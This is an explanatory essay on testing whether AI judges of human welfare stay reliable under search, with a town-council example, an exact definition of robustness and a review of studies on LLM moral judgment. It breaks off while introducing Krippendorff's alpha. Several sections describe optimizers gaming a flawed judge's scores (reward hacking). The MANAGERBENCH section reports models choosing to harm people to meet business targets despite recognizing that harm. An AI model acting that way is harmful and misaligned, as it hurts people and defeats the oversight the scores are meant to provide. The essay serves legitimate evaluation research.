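# What would count as evidence that an AI's judgments of human welfare are robust

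## What it means for a welfare judgment to be robust

A welfare judgment rates or ranks situations by how well the people in them fare. Doctors, town planners and parents make such judgments all the time, and AI systems now make them too. A language model will usually give a sensible answer when asked how good a described person's life is, or which of two housing plans would leave the tenants better off. Developers also use such judgments to select outputs: one model produces many candidate plans or replies, a second model scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one or train on it. Most of the worry about robustness comes from this second use, because the scoring model has to be right about whatever the search turns up, rather than just the sorts of cases people happen to face and ask about.

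The judge is the AI system whose ratings are being tested. The reference standard is whatever testers compare those ratings with, such as a human panel's verdict.

Current AI judges do fairly well on ordinary cases. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction, which the same people had already reported in the World Values Survey. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with 0.217 points more satisfaction in the survey and 0.239 to 0.284 points more in the models' predictions. The models were about right for the typical person, but their predictions varied much too little among people in similar circumstances. Within an income group, the standard deviation averaged 2.168 for people's answers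 and ranged from 0.864 to 1.642 for the models' predictions.

Reported satisfaction is only one thing that "faring well" might mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three kinds of theory that philosophers usually distinguish. Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that it includes certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, whose value to a person doesn't reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants.

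The choice between these accounts usually hardly matters, because friends and good health please people, are things people want, and appear on everybody's list of what is good for people. The accounts disagree in unusual cases. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives a person any experiences they like for the rest of their life, and he thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which is a problem for hedonists. Derek Parfit imagined a free, endlessly available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies one more strong desire each day, but it is hard to see what they have gained, which is a problem for the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants.

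### A town with three futures

Suppose a town council asks a model to rate written descriptions of the town's future from 0 to 100 for how well the residents fare.

In one description, local employers move to a four-day week at the same pay, and the model scores it 72. In another, residents live for 300 years in good health, and the model scores it 85. In the last, engineers have altered the residents to want only plain porridge, a warm room and a steady background hum, all of which are cheap to supply. Every resident has everything they want, and the model scores it 97.

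A council officer could have written the first description, but the last one came from a program. The program generated a million descriptions and repeatedly rewrote the ones the model rated highly, and this one scored highest. It is an optimized scenario, a situation that someone found by searching for what the judge rates highly.

On the simplest desire theory, 97 is about right. An objective-list theorist would put the town near the bottom because friendship and knowledge have gone, and a hedonist's rating would depend on whether the porridge is pleasant. Parfit's drug example is a problem for the desire theorist here, because the engineers have done to a whole town what the drug does to one user. The desire theorist could count only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed, but this doesn't help if the alteration goes deep enough that fully informed residents would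 still want porridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, a brilliant and well-informed mathematician whose overriding wish is to count blades of grass, as philosophical bedrock, where some people will accept that this is the best life for her and others won't.

### Why a search finds the judge's errors

The altered town is an example of an older problem. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that a powerful enough machine with such a goal would fill space with microscopic smiley faces.

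*Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains how maximizing a score can lead to extreme results. If the score counts smiles, the top-scoring arrangement of matter contains as many smiles as possible, so each one is as small as possible. The score doesn't include size, so the search is free to push size to an extreme. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained features to extreme values. Edge instantiation occurs when the best-scoring case of a concept is an extreme one that people would not accept as a case of it. In the altered town, the score rewards satisfied wants but nothing holds the wants themselves fixed, so the easy way to get a high score is to change them.

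Patching the score helps less than one would hope. Arbital illustrates this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, where an artificial servant told to fill a cauldron floods the building. If the servant is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the rest. Similarly, if the town's engineers are forbidden to alter adults, the next top-scoring description may be one where schools raise children to want very little.

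Hibbard objected that a superintelligent system would recognize human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied in the essay *Magical Categories* that the training examples don't determine which concept the system learns. A set of photographs with smiles marked as positive and frowns, cats and boats marked as negative fits equally well with a concept of "smile" that includes the molecular smiley face and one that excludes it. People reject the tiny face because of what they want the concept for, and the photographs don't contain that information. In a later piece for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky added that such a machine would at first make real people smile, so experiments would seem to confirm the method. The failure would come later, when the machine had more options.

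Hibbard's objection has held up on the narrow point. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written in 2023 about GPT-4, Matthew Barnett argued that language models could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, and could do so openly in reply to a question. He took this as evidence that spelling out human values is easier than Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested. That seems right for outcomes that somebody thinks to ask about, and few people would now expect a leading model to approve of a galaxy of smiley faces. We still don't know whether a million descriptions that nobody has thought about would include one that the model rates at 97 and people would reject. It is much easier for a model to match people's judgments on typical cases than to stay reliable when someone selects descriptions for their high scores.

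Choosing the option a judge rates highest tends to select an overestimate, even when the judge has no systematic bias. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and a judge estimates each with an unbiased error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, because it tends to be one whose error happened to be positive. With a thousand such options, the average overestimate is about 3.2.

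Searching for high ratings also favors cases where the judge is least reliable. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on what happens when a powerful system optimizes an imperfect measure, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, which someone can estimate to within a couple of dollars, and five that lose $20 each, where the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Whoever picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten. A judge's errors are presumably largest on descriptions unlike any it has encountered before, so the search will tend to move toward those.

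*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves against a model's scores, reports that the optimizer favoured the region where those scores diverge from human judgment, because scores are easiest to raise there. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes what usually happens when a model is trained too much against a flawed proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the developers want. The score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls.

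None of this makes failure inevitable. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which it occurs, and it describes a case where choosing the highest score is still the best policy. In that case, score and true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, and the chosen option has less true value than the score indicated, but probably still a lot. So knowing that a judge makes errors tells us little unless we also know how large those errors get among the scenarios it rates most highly.

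### Three meanings of "robust"

People who call a judge's verdicts robust may mean that rewording the case doesn't change them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Small surface edits changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts, which is mostly within the variation seen when the same model is asked again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions mattered more than changing the story. Verdicts under two structured versions of the task agreed only 67.6% of the time. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found that inserting irrelevant emotional pictures and anecdotes could shift models' moral judgments by over 30%, even where the right answer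 was clear. Both papers are about moral verdicts, not welfare ratings, but there is no obvious reason to expect the council's judge to be steadier. The council could easily check by describing the four-day week in several ways and seeing whether the rating of 72 changes. This check is convenient because it needs no opinion about the right number, but that also limits what it can show, since a judge that gives the altered town 97 under every phrasing would pass.

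"Robust" can also mean accurate on unfamiliar cases, such as the 300-year town, since no survey has included anyone aged 240. A mild form of this difficulty already arises with existing people. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four models predicted life satisfaction for 64,000 people in 64 countries from short written profiles, and their accuracy varied by country. The harder form is that a new situation can raise considerations that were absent from older cases. *Magical Categories* gives the example of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, which contain nothing that would help anyone decide whether to switch off a modern patient's life support. Likewise, a judge can learn little from ordinary lives about a third career at 150, or about a town where the same people hold the good jobs for two centuries. Nobody chose the 300-year town because the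 judge liked it, so the judge may rate it too high or too low, and the natural way to measure this kind of accuracy is to average over a sample of unfamiliar cases.

The remaining meaning of robustness is accuracy on the worst case that a search can find, which averages don't measure. Suppose a judge is almost perfect on 999,999 descriptions out of a million but wrongly gives 97 to the one with the porridge. Its average accuracy is excellent, but the search will still return the porridge description to the council.

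### An exact definition

Let J(s) be the judge's rating of a scenario s, and let R(s) be the rating that the reference standard gives it, on the same scale. Let B be a budget, meaning an amount of search, and let S(B) be the set of scenarios that someone could find with that budget. Choose a tolerance e, the largest overrating one is prepared to live with. The judge is robust at budget B, relative to R, if

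J(s) − R(s) ≤ e for every s in S(B).

If R gives the altered town 15, the gap is 97 − 15 = 82. With a tolerance of 10, the judge fails once the search budget is large enough to reach that town, however well it does everywhere else.

The condition limits only overrating, because that is what a search for high scores exploits. But a judge that gives every scenario 0 would pass, so it helps to add a selection version, which evaluates the scenario the judge would choose. Let s\* be the scenario in S(B) that the judge rates highest. The selection version measures R(s\*) and how far it falls below the highest value of R in S(B).

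A judge that meets the first condition partly meets the second. It overrates nothing by more than e, so R(s\*) is at least J(s\*) − e. With a tolerance of 10, a winner rated at 97 is worth at least 87. Showing that the winner is also close to the best available scenario requires a limit on underrating too. Suppose the judge underrates the truly best scenario, t, by at most d. Then J(s\*) ≥ J(t) ≥ R(t) − d, and subtracting e for possible overrating gives R(s\*) ≥ R(t) − d − e. The council therefore loses at most d + e points by trusting the judge's choice.

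A judge can meet the second condition without meeting the first. If it rates every scenario in the set exactly 20 points too high, it fails the first condition at a tolerance of 10 but still picks the best scenario every time. Smith and Winkler's three options are all worth zero, so the chooser loses nothing even though the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The second condition is enough for a council that only wants to choose among plans, but the council needs the first if it takes the 97 as an estimate of how well residents will live.

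Selection can also go badly in ordinary scenarios, because a judge whose scores look good overall may be poor at telling similar options apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Overall, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many teams would find acceptable. Yet choosing the response the judge scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the agreement was about which prompts drew good responses in general. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and about two-thirds of the pairs were ties. When Landesberg had the judge compare two responses directly, the share of the possible improvement captured on a separate set of matched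 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, so some of the problem lay in the scoring format. The study covered only chatbot answers, and choosing among four is very weak selection. But the lesson also applies to the town, where a judge might reliably separate famine from prosperity and still be little use for ranking four plans for the same high street.

Under both versions of the definition, "this judge is robust" is neither true nor false until someone specifies R, the reference standard whose verdict counts as correct, and B, the amount of searching the judge must withstand. The judge is right about the altered town if R is a simple desire theory, but off by perhaps 80 points if R is an objective list. People may be unable to judge such a world themselves, which is a problem for using a panel of residents as a neutral R. The budget matters as much. With a very small budget, S(B) is a handful of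 ordinary descriptions, and most current models would probably pass. With no limit, S(B) contains every town that anyone could describe, and it would be surprising if any judge passed. Testers can measure the budget in queries, computation, expert hours or distance from ordinary scenarios. By any of these measures, a larger budget can only add scenarios, so a judge that passes at one budget also passes at every smaller one but may fail at a larger one.

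### Judging well and acting well

A judge could satisfy the definition and still belong to a system that behaves badly, because rating an outcome is different from choosing it. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this difference. It puts models in the role of a manager who must choose between meeting a business target by hurting people and sparing the people but missing the target. In a parallel set of scenarios, meeting the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

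People and models rated which option did more harm to humans on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the option serving the target was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. On the scenarios with human victims, people averaged 2.14 and the eight model configurations ranged from 1.07 to 2.99. On the furniture scenarios, people averaged 4.00 and the models ranged from 3.61 to 5.17. The models could evidently tell which scenarios involved harm to people.

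The models' choices did not follow their harm ratings. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, rated the human harm as more severe than people did, at 1.07 (lower is more severe), but chose the harmless option only 6.86% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 44.05% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.02%. When the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, Gemini's figure fell to 0.70%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest harm ratings, at 2.99, yet avoided the harm most often, in 95.87% of cases. It was also so cautious that it accepted damage to the furniture to meet the target only 12.85% of the time.

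The agreement on harm is fairly coarse. It holds between averages, the ratings come from 25 annotators, and the researchers built the scenarios so that one option was plainly worse for people. Simhi and colleagues also note that the scenarios are synthetic and that the two-option format kept the models from proposing anything better. So the benchmark is good evidence that these 2025 models did not act on the harm they recognized, but much weaker evidence that their welfare judgments were accurate in finer detail. It also complicates any attempt to test a model's welfare judgments by watching what it does. Sonnet 4's choices in the scenarios with human victims could pass for excellent judgment about welfare, but the model also made sacrifices to protect objects such as chairs.

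## When a passed test is evidence, and why consistency is not enough

Testers can check only some of the scenarios that a search might reach, so they have to decide how much a pass is worth. That depends on how easily a fragile judge, one that fails the definition of robustness at the budget that matters, would have passed the same test. Suppose the council's officers pick 200 past planning decisions, collect residents' ratings of how things turned out, and find that the judge's ratings are close to the residents'. A robust judge would pass this test, but so would a judge whose only fault is that it gives 97 to towns where engineers have altered what people want, because no past planning decision altered anyone's desires. The council has therefore learned something about how the judge rates ordinary planning, but almost nothing about the scenarios it rates highest.

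### How much a pass is worth

The usual way to put a number on this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | robust) / P(pass | fragile).

The numerator is the chance that a robust judge passes, and the denominator is the chance that a fragile one does. By Bayes' theorem, the council should multiply its odds that the judge is robust by this ratio. If it starts at 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. Suppose a robust judge would pass the planning test 95% of the time and a fragile one 90%. The ratio is about 1.06, and a pass raises the council's probability from 20% to 21%. If a fragile judge would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and a pass raises the probability from 20% to 83%.

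P(pass | fragile), the probability that a fragile judge passes the test, is hard to estimate. A judge can be fragile in many ways, and a test may catch nearly all the judges that lose track of long descriptions but miss nearly all those that overrate altered desires. This probability is an average over such faults, weighted by how likely each one is, and nobody has good grounds for choosing the weights. Testers can at least estimate the chance of passing with a particular fault by planting that fault in a judge and checking whether the test exposes it.

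Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, proposes a requirement that doesn't use the weights. A result is good evidence for a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Mayo calls this severity. A severe test of a judge would probably have exposed a fault if the judge had it. Testers can apply the requirement to one fault at a time, which gives them a list of the faults the test would have caught but no overall probability that the judge is robust. A council deciding whether to use the judge would want that probability, but the list describes the planning test more accurately, because it would show altered desires as a fault that nobody had looked for.

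Severity and the likelihood ratio usually point the same way, but they don't always. If a test demands a match to within one point on forty disputed scenarios, 95% of judges might fail it whether they are robust or not. A fragile judge would probably have failed, yet the likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass is just luck. Mayo needs the condition about fit to exclude this case. For a pass to be evidence of robustness, a robust judge must also have had a better chance of passing than a fragile one.

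They also differ over whether it matters what the tester would have done if the results had been different. Suppose a tester keeps adding scenarios and stops as soon as the running total looks good. The likelihood ratio depends only on the recorded passes and failures, so it is the same as if the tester had fixed the number of scenarios in advance. For Mayo, the stopping rule matters because it gave a fragile judge more chances to look good. Defenders of the ratio can reasonably reply that if both hypotheses specify exact failure rates, the chance that a fragile judge ever reaches a ratio of 20 in favor of robustness is at most 1 in 20, however long the tester goes on. But this protection depends on how accurately the tester has described the fragile judge, which was already the weak point.

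### Three thousand scenarios without a failure

Suppose the council now draws 3,000 descriptions at random from the pool that its program writes, asks residents to rate all of them, and finds none that the judge overrates by more than the tolerance. If the judge fails on a fraction p of the pool, the chance of seeing no failures in n random descriptions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, p is about 0.1%, so the council can say with 95% confidence that the judge fails on less than about one description in a thousand.

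That would be reassuring if people only showed the judge a few random descriptions, but the program goes through a million. The test can't rule out a failure rate of just under 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million descriptions. If the judge rates those above everything else, the program will return one of them.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 3,000 random descriptions | Expected failures in a million |
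|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

A judge that fails on one description in 10,000 would pass the council's test about three times out of four, yet there would still be 100 descriptions the program could find on which it fails. Passing the test favors a flawless judge over this one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.35. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the judge rarely fails, but weak evidence that a search won't find a failure.

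Drawing a bigger random sample is not a practical fix. Suppose the council wants a million descriptions to have at most a 5% chance of containing any failure. To be 95% confident of that, it would need residents to rate about 58 million descriptions and find no failures. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the pool the council sampled from, and the program keeps rewriting the descriptions it scores highest, so its later candidates come from outside that pool.

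The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a failure only matters to the search if the judge rates it near the top. If the judge gives a dull suburb 60 and residents would give it 40, the program will never pick the suburb. This suggests that the residents' time would be better used on the descriptions that the judge rates highest. In the example with 1,000 failures at the top, the first description they saw would reveal the problem.

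The choice of cases can also reverse the result of a real test. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 12 short moral dilemmas from published datasets. The models had to say which features of each case mattered, how much and why, what to conclude, and what else one would need to know. The researchers then asked 590 people to compare pairs of answers, drawn from the models' answers and the best answers from a group of non-experts. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

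For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new dilemmas, removed the morally loaded language, and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. In the published dilemmas, the relevant facts were already singled out, so a model that couldn't find them unaided could still pass. The new dilemmas were also unpublished, so no model could have memorized them. It is hard to say how much of the reversal came from the clutter and how much from the novelty, but either way, a fragile model could pass the first experiment.

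### What rewording can refute

A consistency test, such as rewording a case to see whether its rating changes, can prove that a judge has made an error even if nobody knows the right rating.

Suppose s and s′ describe the same situation, so that R(s) = R(s′). If the judge overrates by at most e and underrates by at most d, then J(s) ≤ R(s) + e and J(s′) ≥ R(s) − d, so the two ratings can differ by at most d + e. If both tolerances are 10, that limit is 20, and a judge that rates the four-day week 72 in one wording and 40 in another has exceeded at least one tolerance.

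This inconsistency doesn't prove that the judge overrates anything, which is the error that a search exploits. Residents might rate the four-day week at 75, in which case both of the judge's ratings are too low. But if the program can choose the wording as well as the situation, it will pick the wording that scores 72, so an inconsistent judge gives a search more ways to get a high rating.

A match between the two ratings is much weaker evidence. A judge that gives every description 50 is perfectly consistent, and so is one that gives the altered town 97 under every wording. Passing is evidence against errors that vary with the phrasing, but not against a stable error, because a judge with a stable error passes just as often as a judge with none, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Stable errors are also harder to correct. The council could reduce erratic errors by asking in several ways and averaging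 the answers, but averaging won't lower the 97.

Models have often failed even this undemanding test. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. They found that very subtle changes to the option labels could change the conclusions one would draw about a model's moral preferences.

Some of the inconsistency is noise, since a model may give different answers when asked the same question again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this noise before interpreting the 129,156 judgments they collected on reworded versions of their Reddit dilemmas. Repeating the unchanged question produced disagreement in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which is clearly more than the noise.

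The verdicts one would expect to be shaky flipped most often. Rewording changed 8.9% of the verdicts that had blamed the other party in a dispute and 54.0% of those that had blamed nobody. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him.

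Changing the instructions gives cleaner evidence, because the instructions contain no information about the dilemma. Moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 100 unaltered dilemmas. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well be steadier, but that needs checking.

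### When a verdict ought to change

A changed verdict is a fault only if nothing relevant has changed. An added detail is relevant if it would change the reference standard's rating. If a second description of the four-day week adds that employers cut everyone's pay, the rating should fall, but it shouldn't change if the description adds only that the weather was warm.

It can be hard to reword a story without changing anything relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their changes in point of view can subtly alter who seems to have acted and with what intention. A reader may also reasonably discount a narrator's claim that a flatmate was rude, but has less reason to do so when the same claim appears in the third person. So the 24.3% probably overstates the models' errors, by an amount that is hard to estimate. The man with the tea had also added a little evidence about his attitude,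 although it seems too weak to justify a new verdict.

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its test. On its account, a robust model must update when it learns something morally relevant and ignore everything else. The paper gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee, which one should normally keep, but not after hearing on the way that one's child has had a medical emergency.

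The researchers started from 200 dilemmas, half facing ordinary people and half facing AI agents. A scripted user discussed each one with a model, raising one point for the proposed action and one against. The researchers varied the order of the two points, whether the user made them in one message or two, whether the user stated an opinion, and whether anything new came up. With four leading models, this came to 48,000 conversations. Another model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), and its scores exactly matched those of human raters on 86% of a sample.

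Remarks about the weather had no effect on the advice, while relevant facts moved it by up to 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas. For instance, if a model had told the user to expose unethical practices at a resort, the user might reply that there was no WiFi and only two hours left. Both results are what one would want. But reversing the order of the two points switched the advice between "do it" and "don't" in 13% to 22% of cases, and the advice tended to favor whichever point came last. Spreading the points over two messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24% of cases. Three of the four models also shifted toward the user's stated opinion, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points.

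The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which the user's opinion did not significantly sway. But in the dilemmas about AI agents, a good new reason from the user in favor of acting also moved it by only 0.15 points on average. Some of its steadiness may be rigidity, though the new reasons it received may also have been less persuasive, which the researchers suggest checking.

The switching rates may make the problem look worse than it is. The researchers deliberately used dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, so many verdicts must have been close calls that a small influence could reverse. For a welfare judge, the size of a shift matters more than whether it reverses the verdict. The council can tolerate its judge giving a plan 49 with the benefits first and 51 with the costs first, but a swing from 30 to 80 would be a more serious problem. A switching rate alone doesn't distinguish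 the two.

Still, a test with both relevant and irrelevant changes is much more severe than one that only rewards keeping the same rating. The judge that gives 50 to everything passes on the weather remarks but fails when a relevant fact is added. When testers can't tell in advance whether a change is relevant, they can also show both versions to people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes such a comparison on 30 moral scenarios, where slight changes in wording made the models' ratings less similar to people's. A judge can fail this kind of comparison by changing its rating when people don't, or by keeping its rating when people change theirs.

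### More consistent and less accurate

At least one experiment suggests that progress in consistency is not a sign of progress in judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding it for arguing well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs for quality of argument, and then trained on its own preferences. It compared each pair in both orders, and a preference that depended on the order counted as a tie.

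The researchers then tested the model on dilemmas it hadn't trained on. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its accuracy at choosing the correct moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It sided with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party was narrating, almost as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%). When the model scored its own answers, the rate at which it accepted questionable premises in a user's request rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The rate also rose when a larger model scored the same answers.

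The order test alone would have suggested that the training worked. Showing the untrained model four worked examples could mislead in the same way, because order-driven flips fell to 2.1% but acceptance of users' premises rose to 29.0%. The trained model's consistency also did not carry over to other tasks. When it compared arguments written by people, the order of presentation reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

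The fall in accuracy on fables is small, and finding the moral of a fable is quite different from rating a town's welfare. The researchers also trained only one size of model and ran each of the three versions of the training only once, although the same pattern appeared in all three. I would not conclude from this that training for consistency usually makes judgment worse. But the experiment does show that consistency can improve a lot without any improvement in judgment.

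Once developers know that evaluators will reverse the options, they can train for it. Fragile judges will then pass almost as often as robust ones, so a good consistency score will be weak evidence of robustness.

### Performance and competence

A judge's accuracy on familiar cases might come from memory, and its consistency might come from training for consistency, so it makes sense to ask how it arrives at its ratings. Julia Haas and colleagues made this question central to a 2026 paper in *Nature* on testing the morality of language models. Co-author Joshua May explained to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, that the main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

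Most of the moral test questions that experts have published, and the commentary on them, are in models' training data, so Haas and colleagues want new questions that models can't answer by guessing. They also want testers to run each scenario in many variants, changing morally relevant details in some and irrelevant ones in others. For example, it matters whether a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, but not whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. They argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. This seems right for welfare, though incomplete. A judge that rates towns by what makes life good there has some chance of correctly rating a town unlike any it has encountered, whereas a judge that has learned which phrases go with high ratings has little.

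Most published tests measure performance. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one evaluate verdicts, and 52 compare the verdicts with a reference standard such as crowd workers' or experts' answers. Only 28 check consistency, 33 ask the model for justifications, and 10 consider whether a verdict is reasonable even if it differs from the reference. Almost all use scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts.

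The survey also found that 66 of the papers use a fixed set of cases. This is a particular problem for optimized scenarios, because the scenarios a judge overrates depend on the judge, and nobody can list them without first searching for them.

Competence does not settle which considerations are relevant. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between predicting the verdicts a population would give and validly deriving a verdict from a moral theory. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other. In the altered town, a judge could reason without error from the simplest desire theory to a rating of 97, citing exactly the facts that the theory makes relevant. An objective-list theorist could agree that every step follows and still find the rating absurd.

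### Good reasons and good verdicts

A judge's stated reasons contain more information than its rating. If it explains the 97 by pointing out that every resident has everything they want, the council can see the problem even if it has no view on the correct rating. Stated reasons can therefore expose a bad judge, but they support a good one only if they influenced the rating, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that they may not.

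Tennant and colleagues found that when a user stated an opinion, the models became more likely to offer reasoning that justified it, such as language that would let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. This was most common right after the user spoke. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dilemma in the third person made the models' explanations more assertive. They conclude that the explanations are better seen as rationalizations of a verdict than as descriptions of how the model reached it.

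Explanations that change along with verdicts prove little, because they would also change if the reasons produced the verdicts. It is more troubling that both change when only the format or the user's opinion differs. If a model can find respectable reasons for either answer, its reasons for the answer it gave offer the council little assurance.

People's assessment of reasons is another weak point. In *A moral Turing test*, participants rated how far they agreed with justifications written by people and by language models. Length and typos influenced their ratings, and they agreed less when they believed an AI had written the justification. A training experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggests that automated assessment has a similar problem. Their model's preferences among arguments matched people's reasonably well, but the training mostly taught it a more prescriptive style,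 with more uses of "must" and fewer of "because". Kierans and colleagues note that a scoring rubric may reward a model for listing a consideration that played no part in its reasoning.

Reasons become better evidence when testers treat them as predictions. Suppose the judge gives a prosperous town a rating of 30 and explains that the residents have no friends. If the tester gives the residents friends and changes nothing else, the rating should rise. If the tester changes only the color of the town hall, the rating should stay near 30. A judge whose explanations don't reflect what affects its ratings will probably fail if the tester makes many such changes, chosen after reading the explanation. If the judge passes, the council learns more than it would from a list of correct verdicts, because it also learns something about what affects the ratings.

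A passed test is evidence only about the kinds of town that the tester tried. An AI judge might respond to friendship in every ordinary town but stop responding to it once residents have everything they want. The tester should therefore try changes to the descriptions that the judge rates highest. For example, the tester could take a town that scores 95, remove the residents' close friends, alter the residents so that they don't miss them, and see whether the rating falls.

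## Agreement with a held-out panel of people

Removing the residents' close friends shows whether the judge's rating responds to friendship, but not how far the rating should fall. For that, the council needs a reference standard, and the obvious one is a panel of people. In the strict form of this test, the panelists had no part in building the judge, and they rate scenarios that its developers kept out of training. The judge passes if it agrees with the panelists about as well as they agree with each other.

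The panel must exclude anyone whose ratings were used to train the AI, because it may have learned that person's quirks. The scenarios also have to be new, since the AI may have memorized published ones. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, gives models vignettes from a human survey that had been public for a decade.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* shows how agreement on familiar items can mislead. It reworded 30 scenarios from a set of 464 on which earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. On a scale from −4 to 4, people gave −2.94 to someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and 0.48 when the last words became "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions −3.90 and −3.82. It is a small, old model, and a current one would probably notice the difference,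 but the earlier correlation of 0.95 did not reveal the problem.

### Why matching the majority is not enough

The simplest score is the share of scenarios on which the judge agrees with most of the panel. Suppose three residents say whether each of 100 plans would leave the town better or worse off, and they unanimously call 95 better and 5 worse. A judge that always answers "better" would score 95% without reading any of the plans.

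Even without this imbalance, it is hard to know what a good score would be, because individual people don't always match the majority either. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected three human answers to each of 500 moral questions from a pool of five annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority 88.3% to 88.9% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. With three annotators and two possible answers, 88.1% agreement between pairs means that about 18% of questions split two to one, so the average annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time. That figure overstates how well the annotators did, since each one's vote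 helped to make the majority. A fair comparison has to score the AI and each person against the same answers, leaving out that person's own.

It also has to allow for agreement by chance. A common way to do this is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement, or how often two ratings of the same scenario differ. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, or how often two ratings drawn at random from the ratings of all scenarios differ. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For ratings from 0 to 100, D_o and D_e usually use the squared difference between two ratings, so large disagreements count for more.

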